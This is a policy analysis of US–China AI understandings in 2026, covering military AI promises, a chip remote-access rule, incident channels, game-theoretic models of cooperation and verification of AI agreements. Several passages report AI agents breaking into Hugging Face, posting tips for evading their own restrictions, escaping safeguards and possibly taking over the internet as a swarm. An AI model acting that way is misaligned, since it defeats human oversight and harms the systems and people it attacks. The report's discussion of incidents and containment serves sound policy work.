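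Leaders also have less incentive to keep a promise about conventional war than one about nuclear weapons, because in a conventional battle the side that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to the side that doesn't. For the same reason, a promise about conventional war would achieve more if both sides kept it.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. He supports the idea behind the understanding. He argued that if nobody defines which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He expected fatal AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

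Liao argued for clear limits, which the two governments have not yet set. He also thought there were too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start a war, escalate a conflict or prolong one. Without such scenarios, officials would struggle to judge which decisions matter most. Some unofficial work had begun before the presidents met. In September the Brookings Institution published *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), in which an American and a Chinese author proposed steps on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

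Another argument for the understanding is that a vague sentence from two presidents gives junior officials permission to work on a more precise one. Jake Sullivan made this argument about the Lima sentence. Wu Xinbo, an expert on US–China relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, made a similar point about the presidents' agreements in general, urging working teams on both sides to communicate more to put them into practice. Which teams would do this for AI and weapons is not publicly known.

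### The chip rule that took effect the same day

The new American controls on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, while Trump was in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had dated its announcement 15 November and filed the text for public inspection the next day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

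BIS (2026) credited the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its announcement. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that this underlined a split among US agencies over whether to issue the rule at all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, KJZZ reported, while Bessent has been more hawkish. The rule also came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal involving suspected chip smuggling, so domestic politics may explain the timing better than the summit does.

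Earlier rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but were less clear about whether they could rent time on the same chips abroad, for example in Malaysia. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover computing as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The new licence requirement applies when a supplier knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia.

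"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. Dividing 12 million by that score gives about 760 chips, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites for the H100 or H200. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on more than 16,000 H100s in 2024. A Chinese company can therefore still rent, without a licence, enough chips to run a modest service, but far too few to train a leading model.

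Data centres that share computing work count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's job between two linked buildings. The rule also applies to chips already installed. A data centre in Brazil that already has its chips, for example, needs authorisation before it begins to serve a large Chinese customer, and centres that already serve one have 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers must find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the centre refuses to provide this information, the US government will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

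Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, because the US government thinks too many chips pass from those countries to forbidden buyers. US-headquartered companies are exempt there if they file reports. The rule exempts recommendation software of the kind online shops use, and it formally repeals President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which nobody had enforced. BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review.

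The rule's legal basis is open to question. BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to regulate remote computing. A data-centre company challenging the rule in court could cite that support and the bureau's earlier advice.

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the meeting went ahead with an honour guard and a fly-past. The Chinese readout does not mention chips, although Xi called on both sides to address each other's trade concerns. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told Global Times (2026) that the two sides must manage the dispute to keep relations from worsening further. He wanted Washington to take concrete steps to repair what it had done.

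CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could work with China to limit military AI while trying to win the AI race. He called these "two very different" matters, and the promise does concern who launches an operation rather than who has better models. On the race, he claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from foreign models, most of them Chinese.

His claim about attacks is wrong as stated, because the hackers in the espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 used Claude, an American model, and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. But his case for keeping the two matters separate doesn't depend on that claim. On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins." That view is harder to reconcile with a limit on military AI, because a commander who holds it will not want to slow his software down so that a person can check it.

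### Between Shenzhen and Miami

American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai while their presidents were in Shenzhen. From 18 to 20 November they held their annual maritime safety talks, reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on an agenda for a working group in 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The account, which comes from the Chinese defence ministry, does not mention AI. If instructed to, these officers would be well placed to work out what "involved" means when an uncrewed American boat meets a Chinese frigate.

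Since then the Pentagon has continued preparing its Autonomous Warfare Command. Neither government appears to have published a text of the understanding, a definition of "major" or a plan for follow-up talks. The presidents could next discuss the understanding at the G20 summit, which Trump will host at his golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. There seems to be no public sign that military AI will be on the agenda.

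Congress could make part of the promise binding on the United States without waiting for China. In June Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills intended to preserve human judgment and accountability as the US armed forces adopt AI. Neither has passed, and both will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January.

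## Why agreement on danger need not wait for agreement on who leads

The United States and China reached all their understandings on AI while competing to lead in it. They can arguably keep doing so, because some outcomes are bad for both countries whoever leads, and avoiding those outcomes changes the balance between them very little. A measure aimed only at preventing such an outcome can therefore leave both better off, even if they agree on nothing else.

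In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German software wiki and posted about 18,000 messages on it, including tips for getting around their own restrictions. Imran Khalid pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) that neither this episode nor the attack on Hugging Face involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. The agents came from the United States, and being ahead in AI did not help it contain them. If China took the lead, the same kind of accident could happen with Chinese agents.

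The second step is harder to defend, because it depends on what a measure requires each side to reveal. Chinese companies gain no chips or models if Washington tells Beijing that an agent has escaped, but they might gain something useful if Washington also explains how the agent got past its safeguards.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended the realist view that states worry about relative gains, or how much they gain from a deal compared with their rival, because no world government protects them and a partner may later become an enemy. A state may therefore reject a deal that would make it richer if its rival would gain more.

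Grieco modeled a state's utility from cooperation as *U = V − k(W − V)*, where *V* is the state's gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how much the state minds the gap between them. If *k* is zero, the state considers only its own gain. Grieco expected *k* to be larger between long-standing adversaries and on security matters, and both conditions apply to Washington and Beijing on AI.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to fixed preferences. In his model, a gap in gains matters when the side that gains more could use its advantage to attack the other. If war would be too damaging to be a real option, the gap matters much less. For AI, the question is then what a rival could do with a given piece of information. China could use a description of an unrepaired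 flaw in hospital software to carry out an attack, but not the telephone number of a duty officer in Washington.

Snidal (1991) showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation most when there are only two competitors. This makes cooperation on AI harder, because the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else. But Snidal also found that the problem is much smaller if the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate.

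Warning a rival about an AI accident is only partly a prisoner's dilemma. If a company's AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's computer systems, the company's government has a selfish reason to report the intrusion, because it wants to avoid retaliation. It is tempted to stay silent mainly when it thinks nobody will trace the intrusion.

### An incident channel in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one country will mistake an AI accident for an attack, and that the resulting clash would cause each side a loss of 1,000. Each then faces an expected loss of 100. An incident channel cuts the chance to 4 per cent and the expected loss to 40, a reduction of 60 for each side. Each side loses 20 by running the channel and disclosing embarrassing facts, so each is 40 better off overall.

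A state that cares only about its own gain accepts. If it instead subtracts 0.8 of its rival's gain from its own (a *k* of 4 in Grieco's formula), it scores 40 minus 32, or 8, and still accepts.

If the rival also learns something worth 15 from the state's disclosures, the rival's gain rises to 55. The state's score is then 40 minus 44, or −4, so it refuses the channel, even though the channel would still leave it 40 better off.

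| Case | Own gain | Rival's gain | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides exchange warnings and learn nothing else | 40 | 40 | 8 | Accept |
| The rival also learns something worth 15 | 40 | 55 | −4 | Refuse |
| Each side learns something worth 15 | 55 | 55 | 11 | Accept |
| The rival learns something worth 15, but a clash would cost each side 2,000 | 100 | 115 | 8 | Accept |

With the original figures, the state can tolerate a leak worth up to 10. It can tolerate more if it learns something in return or if the danger is greater.

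This helps explain why the talks cover incidents and not model designs. A hospital under attack needs only a few facts, and those would not help a Chinese laboratory build a better model. An account of how an American company trained the agent could be worth far more than 15 to that laboratory, but would do almost nothing to prevent a misunderstanding.

The example also supports Chris McGuire's point, reported by VOA, that a close race complicates talks. If China were ten years behind, Washington could ignore a small leak. In a close race the same leak might matter, so each government gives more weight to what the other gains. Raising that weight from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the largest tolerable leak from 10 to about 4.

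### What the leader and the follower fear

The country that leads in AI usually has more to lose from disclosure. If American and Chinese specialists each describe how they test their best model, the Chinese specialists probably learn more, because the American model is probably better.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless presented the American lead as the reason talks were possible. In May 2026 he told CNBC that he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He wanted to write "US best practices, US values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world" (AsiaOne, *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*). Bessent was talking about bargaining strength, and a government that is confident of setting the agenda can still be careful about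 what its delegates say.

China was behind in 2024 too, yet it was the reluctant party in Geneva. One explanation is that its delegates did not take the danger seriously. If they thought a channel would cut the chance of a clash only from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, they would expect to gain 6 from it and lose 20, so they would refuse even if they ignored American gains.

Two Americans who were in Geneva suspect that the Chinese had other motives. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, doubts Chinese claims of ignorance about the risks. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, he says that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China has not fallen behind by choice. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, said that the Chinese side had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage", according to WBOI's *How the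 last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026).

Limits on the technology are riskier for the country that is behind, unlike disclosure, which is riskier for the leader. If both countries promised not to build any model stronger than today's best American one, China could draw level with the United States but not overtake it for as long as the promise held. An incident channel needs no limits and little disclosure, which may be why the two governments agreed on one before anything more ambitious.

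China's view of the danger also seems to have changed. Center saw more concern among Chinese researchers than in 2024 and somewhat more openness from China's leaders, and thought that having several capable models had given the country confidence. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a figure from the safety consultancy Concordia AI that the monthly number of papers on advanced AI safety published in China rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. These papers don't commit the government to anything, but its officials can consult the researchers who write them.

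### Agreements that ask little

States keep most of the international agreements they sign, even without penalties for breaking them. In the early 1990s a group of scholars concluded from this that enforcement mattered little and that most violations came from vague wording or a lack of means to comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom objected in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly choose agreements that require only "modest departures" from what they would have done anyway.

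They compared this to a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. A school board member might wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless.

Downs and colleagues call an agreement deep if it makes states behave very differently than they would have without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, so the greater the punishment needed to prevent it. In their example, two countries each charge 100 per cent tariffs. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to uphold a treaty that cuts the tariffs by 5 per cent. Even if each side threatens never to cooperate again, the largest cut the two can sustain is about 37 per cent.

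Some famous arms agreements look shallow by this measure. The American–Soviet agreement of 1972 on strategic missiles froze the number of land-based launchers at existing levels, counting those the Soviet Union was already building. Its successor, SALT II, reduced launchers but would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was deeper, but Downs and colleagues hesitated to treat it as proof that deep agreements can work without enforcement, because the Soviet system was close to its end.

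Most of the US–China understandings on AI are shallow in the same sense. Even before Lima, neither leader intended to let a computer decide on nuclear war, and in the September agreement on incidents the two governments promised only to send messages. Keeping such promises for ten years would be weak evidence that they would also keep a promise to stop training stronger models, because the temptation to cheat would be greater. A laboratory that secretly broke that promise could gain the lead in AI, while a government that fails to report an accident mostly avoids embarrassment.

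This weakens Melanie Sisson's hope that a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Small agreements can build the habits and contacts that officials need, but a deeper agreement would also need a stronger way to deter cheating.

Shallow agreements can still be worth having, because depth measures how much states change their behaviour, not how much harm they avoid. In the example above, each side spends 20 to save 60. Downs and colleagues objected to treating shallow agreements as a model for harder ones, not to shallow agreements themselves.

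The Shenzhen understanding is shallow if it covers only the decision to launch a war and much deeper if it covers each attack on a crewed ship.

### Research that rivals can share

Rivals sometimes also do technical work together. American and Chinese AI researchers co-author more papers than researchers from any other pair of countries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which kinds of safety research suit such partners.

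They considered the risks that joint work could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then judged how far each risk applied to four areas of work.

| Area | Example | A risk between rivals | Bucknall and colleagues' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
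| Verification research | Proving how much computing power went into training a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments promote standards that favour their own companies | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety research | A partner uses them to build dangerous systems | More difficult |
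| Evaluations | Testing models for hacking ability | A partner learns how to bring out that ability | More difficult |

The paper offers a reasoned judgement, not experimental results, and it assesses the risks of joint work but not the benefits. It does not advise governments to avoid the two harder areas.

Protocols suit rivals because a protocol mostly records what both sides already know. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues suggested agreeing on a common definition of an incident, on what type and size of incident must be reported, and on who should receive which information. The governments' announcements of September 2026 left nearly all of this undecided. Protocols carry a political risk, however, because states and companies tend to use standard-setting to advance their own interests. Bessent's plan to spread American practices around the world would probably make Beijing suspicious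 for this reason.

The exchange on testing that Bessent proposed in November falls under evaluations, one of the harder areas. To test whether a model can do something dangerous, testers try to get the best performance out of it, and their methods may improve the model for everyone. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products.

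Sometimes the leading country gains by giving a safety technique away. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A Soviet warhead that went off without orders could have started a war, so Americans became safer even if they got nothing in return. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A reliable way to keep an AI agent inside its test environment might be a modern equivalent, if an American company could explain the method without describing the agent.

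### Leaks and false comfort

The first objection to talks is the risk of theft, which Senator Richard Blumenthal feared. Information could leak even without a spy, because American specialists would have to describe what a model can do to explain why it worries them. Knowing that something is possible saves a competitor years of looking in the wrong places. Because the United States is ahead, it would give away more than it got back.

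Former American officials interviewed by Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* replied that talks also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is the third case in the table of invented figures, where both sides learn something and both accept. Americans have things to learn, since Concordia AI reports that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any model they released over the past year.

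No public evidence shows that the Geneva meeting leaked American technology. That proves little, because a leak might stay secret and the meeting did not get far into technical matters. The copying that the White House complains about took place through ordinary access to American models, and cancelling the talks would not stop it. Blumenthal's colleagues don't divide neatly by party either. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, and James Lankford, a Republican, were both open to a dialogue in Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*

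A second worry is that an agreement could make officials careless. They might spend less on watching Chinese networks because a channel exists, or believe Beijing when it calls a deliberate attack an accident. Something like this happened after the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. Japan broke it repeatedly, and one of its cruisers was 20 per cent larger than announced. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it knew of or suspected, according to work cited by Downs and colleagues.

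In the invented example, the channel would stop being worthwhile only if carelessness pushed the chance of a clash back up from 4 to 8 per cent. Washington has shown little sign of relaxing so far. Five days after the September summit it announced its Autonomous Warfare Command, and in November it tightened the chip rules. False comfort is more likely to develop over several quiet years.

Center's remedy was a way to "test, press and verify" whatever China agrees to. Checking compliance is easier for an incident channel than for most promises because the victim can compare a warning with its own computer records, though this doesn't help with incidents that nobody reports.

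### Chips as the price of talking

If Washington wants safety talks more than Beijing does, Beijing can demand concessions in return for attending. Chinese delegates shifted the discussion to export controls in Geneva, and could do so again whenever Americans raise a danger. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes a pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind and wins concessions that Washington later regrets, and cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cyber negotiations under President Barack Obama. The cyber negotiations are a weak example because, by Obama's account, the 2015 agreement required no change from the United States.

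The H200 clearances reported in May 2026 would have had little value as a concession, because Trump had announced the H200 policy five months earlier and Chinese companies were slow to buy the chips. The timing looked suspicious because the news broke just as Bessent was announcing talks on guardrails. He said that he knew nothing about the approvals and that the Commerce Department made such decisions, according to AsiaOne.

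The events of November are better evidence that Beijing was not trading its cooperation for chips. Washington restricted remote access to chips three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and Bessent still reported an understanding afterward. If Beijing had been making such a trade, it would have had reason to withhold cooperation then. But Beijing has not confirmed Bessent's account, so it may have withheld more than he suggested.

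The Chinese version of this objection is a demand that Washington ease its restrictions first, since anything China disclosed about its AI's failures could otherwise help justify new ones. According to The Korea Times, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned before the September summit that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. He Weiwen similarly called for American concessions after the November rule, although he was discussing trade relations rather than AI safety.

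Beijing has good reason for this suspicion, since Washington has already justified its chip controls on security grounds. But that is a better reason to refuse limits than to refuse warnings. If an American AI agent is running out of control in a Chengdu hospital's systems, China gains nothing by waiting for the chip rules to change before it accepts a warning. Beijing did not wait for that change before agreeing with Washington on the incident channel. In the weeks before the September summit, Washington had threatened sanctions over the copying of American models and Beijing had accused it of running a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

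The Korea Times opinion piece argues that the two governments should keep safety talks separate from their economic contest, so that neither can use a shared danger as a bargaining chip. They have done roughly the opposite by giving the talks to trade officials. The record so far suggests that the same officials can negotiate both subjects without combining them into one bargain, but it covers only a few months of a trade truce.

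### When safer also means stronger

The most fundamental objection is that nobody can separate safety from advantage, because the same system provides both. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers and rewarding the ones they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers and also more useful, so a laboratory that learned the method to improve safety would also get a better product. Likewise, targeting software that never mistakes an airliner for a bomber is both safer and more effective as a weapon.

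This objection largely holds for methods. Bucknall and colleagues call such side effects "capability externalities", and note that safety advances can also make a system more suitable for release. Even a better way of containing agents has this problem, since a company that trusts its containment may give its agents more power. The objection is much less convincing for facts about a single event. A Chinese laboratory cannot improve its model by learning, for example, that an American agent entered a hospital network at 9.04.

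Some Americans would reject even this, because they think the race will have only one winner. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May 2026 that this belief was why there was almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. A government that held it consistently would count its rival's gain as an equal loss to itself. The channel in the example would score 40 minus 40, or zero, and any leak would make the score negative.

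But such a government would also have to be indifferent to losing a city as long as its rival lost one too, and hardly anyone believes a real government would be. Trump wants to win, but he also wants to avoid an accidental war with China, and he agreed to hold talks within a week of Mehta's remark.

### When Beijing stops answering

China cut off military talks in 2022 and refused a call during the balloon crisis in 2023. A channel that works only when relations are good would fail when misunderstandings are most dangerous. If two-thirds of the risk the channel could remove arises during crises, when Beijing does not answer, the channel's benefit to each side in the example falls from 60 to 20, which only just covers the cost.

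Unofficial talks have helped repair such breaks. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on the National Security Council, told KPBS that after 2022 the Americans used these talks to suggest how military contacts might resume, at what level and on which topics. Officials then took these ideas into formal negotiations, and the presidents restored the contacts at Woodside. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said that years of quiet unofficial dialogue had made the Lima statement on nuclear weapons possible. He took part in such talks and so may overrate them, but the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University did keep their dialogue going through the worst of these years.

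Professors can help restart official contact, but they cannot pass on an urgent warning in the meantime, so the incident channel would have to survive a crisis. It might do better than the military lines, because Beijing saw those as a service to American patrols near its coast and could cut them to show anger without losing much. If Beijing refused a warning about an American agent in China's power grid, the Chinese public would suffer first. But Beijing would have less reason to answer American questions about a Chinese agent, especially during a dispute over Taiwan.

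## What the talks leave out

An incident channel would deal only with accidents that had already begun, even if it stayed open through every crisis. None of the understandings limits the speed or scale of either country's AI development. They also leave out chips, access to AI models, hacking by the two states, most conventional weapons, and the use of AI to detect attacks or choose targets. On some of these subjects, one government made a request that the other refused, while on others there is no public sign that either made a proposal.

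| Subject | Has either government raised it with the other? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pace and scale of AI development | No public sign | Both criticised a private proposal |
| Chips and computing power | Yes, China since 2024 | Washington made no promises |
| Access to models, and copying of them | Unclear | Public accusations on both sides |
| Espionage and hacking of infrastructure | Yes, the United States in 2024 and 2026 | Beijing denied it or pointed to American hacking |
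| Conventional autonomous weapons | Only in Bessent's account of Shenzhen | No text, and perhaps only "major" actions |
| AI in nuclear warning | Probably, before Lima | China accepted narrower words |
| AI in choosing targets | No public sign | Washington helped remove a rule on it from a UN text |

### Requests that went nowhere

Chinese officials have asked for looser chip controls since the Geneva talks of 2024. By October 2025 this was also one of Xi's main demands in the trade negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trade deal or trade truce?* (2025). Nicholas Burns, President Biden's former ambassador to China, warned at the time that easy access to advanced chips "would only help" the Chinese army compete with American forces. Washington has loosened some controls, but it did so unilaterally and can reverse the decision. KJZZ reported that after the Shenzhen meeting Trump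 said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept it getting none, though he added that China would then make its own. Unlike the incident channel, a promise to supply chips would directly reduce the American lead.

The United States has twice raised the hacking of its infrastructure, but Trump has said both countries do it. A ban would also be hard to verify. Hidden access to a power grid is valuable only while the grid's owner doesn't know about it. If American investigators found Chinese hackers in an American grid, they might have to reveal how they did so to prove it, which would help the hackers hide better next time.

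Washington also accuses Chinese companies of copying American AI models, and Beijing objects to being shut out of the most powerful ones. Neither government's published texts mention either complaint as part of the AI Dialogue. As of mid-September, the Trump administration had still not imposed sanctions for copying, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in the article that Washington had to "tread carefully" because Beijing could cut off rare earths. A promise not to copy would have the same weakness as the 2015 promise on commercial theft, because a government could deny knowing who was behind the accounts used for copying.

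On nuclear warning, American officials reportedly urged China before the Geneva talks to join a declaration. China declined to endorse the broader Seoul text and then accepted the Lima sentence. It isn't public whether the Americans asked for more in Lima.

The United States is at least as reluctant as China to accept a rule on choosing targets, as the UN talks of September 2026 showed. Neither government is known to have suggested such a rule to the other.

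The largest omission is the pace of AI development, which the texts from the September summit don't mention. Before the summit, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, urged the two governments to "explicitly begin to discuss" how to moderate that pace, though it didn't expect a treaty.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

The politics of these gaps differ, but the larger ones share a practical problem. A state that gives up something valuable wants to check that its rival has done the same, and the access it needs to check also reveals things the rival has good reason to hide.

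Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Distrust alone would not prevent a deal, because a state could open its territory to inspectors until nobody doubted its compliance.

In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon and another watches for it. In simplified form, ignoring the lower value people place on the future, the first state keeps its promise if

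*[p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and *t* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, *G* is what the cheater gains from having the weapon rather than being punished, and *c* is what the attempt costs. The left side of the formula is the reward for compliance that the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

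These figures are invented for illustration: *S* is 60, *G* is 200 and *c* is 5. If an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, the temptation is 35, and monitoring must catch about 48 per cent of attempts to outweigh it. At a 30 per cent chance, the temptation is 55 and monitoring must catch about 88 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman add that access has an upper limit, beyond which the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack or outbuild the other than to keep the deal. If access up to that limit allows only 60 per cent detection, a deal is possible in the slower case but not the faster one. Restrictions on AI models resemble the faster case, because a laboratory can train a new model in months, while a battleship took years to build.

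The great powers limited battleships between the world wars because dockyards built them in the open, where spies and newspapers could count them. Small violations of the tonnage limits still escaped notice. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, whom Britain refused to accept. Its naval minister worried that inspectors would discover how far British stocks had run down, which he called the "bareness of the cupboard".

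During the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared the Americans would use what inspectors saw to overthrow him. Senior American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons he no longer had. An AI laboratory that refused inspectors to protect its models could raise the same suspicion.

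Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify an agreement without exposing military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors of intermediate-range missiles go anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept this at its own factories. In later talks, American officials devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles made there. That helped make the 1987 treaty possible.

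### What outsiders could check in AI

AI verification researchers are looking for an equivalent of that sensor. They have focused on computing power because it is the most physical part of AI. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 would draw about 11 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 9,000 American homes. A site that size needs a large power connection and gives off heat, and both are hard to hide.

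*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that a limit on computing is a substitute for what governments would really want, which is a ban on dangerous AI itself. The paper says nobody understands the dangers well enough to write that ban, so it proposes checking that nobody uses chips for large training runs and leaving alone any computers too small for one.

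From the outside, a data centre that is training a model can look much like one that is answering customers' questions. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer a question by itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would therefore limit how fast chips can send data to one another, so that a centre could keep serving customers but could not easily train a large new model. The treaty would also keep inspectors on site continuously.

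*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how such checks would work. It is a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, and had not been peer reviewed. It covers computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months. An inspector would have to establish that a company described its declared work accurately and did no other work in secret.

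To check declared work, an inspector could pick one hour at random from a three-month training run, repeat it on chips that both governments trust, and compare the results. To look for undeclared work, the inspector could compare the total chip-hours used with the chip-hours declared. Sixteen thousand chips running for 90 days provide about 35 million chip-hours. If the power meters show that the chips were busy throughout and the declared jobs account for only 25 million, more than a quarter of the capacity went to undeclared work.

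Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of gathering such evidence:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what they do
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

Until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get round the chip features, the copying devices and the sensors. Whistleblowing and interviews could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation to foreigners would take an enormous risk.

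Even perfect measurements would not show whether a rule makes anyone safer. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors might prove a company trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, even if the model was still dangerous.

| What a promise might cover | How an outsider could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of large data centres | Satellite images, power connections, spying | Chips spread over many small sites |
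| Use of chips in a known centre | Meters, copied data, logs | Most of the equipment isn't ready |
| Size of a training run | Repeating parts of it on trusted chips | Needs access to code and data, kept secret |
| Results of safety tests | Testing a model whose identity inspectors have confirmed | Reveals something about the tests and the model |
| Software inside a weapon | Almost no way from outside | An engineer can change it after the inspector leaves |

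The last row explains much of what the military understandings leave out. To confirm that an American drone attacks only targets that an officer has picked, Chinese inspectors would need to read its software. That would also show them how the drone recognises a tank, and their army could then disguise its tanks. An engineer could also install a different version an hour after the inspectors left. Missile-warning software has the same problem, since anyone who learns how it distinguishes a missile from sunlight on clouds also learns how to fool it.

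The two governments could check a rule about behaviour more easily than one about software. If they agreed to keep armed, uncrewed boats at least five miles from each other's crewed ships, radar would show most violations without anyone inspecting the boats' code. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea also set rules for behaviour that each side could observe.

### Calls to go further

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories wanted the means of slowing down to exist before anyone needed them. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers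 urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the companies increasingly believed that progress might soon have to slow, but feared that any company slowing alone would lose.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for slowing model improvement, though not for halting training. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

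His plan has three parts. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third-party evaluator could in principle remove the conflict between openness and security by reporting only whether a state is complying. But both sides would have to trust the evaluator. Beijing would be unlikely to accept the word of an American group such as METR about an American laboratory, and Washington would be no more likely to trust a Chinese group in Shanghai.

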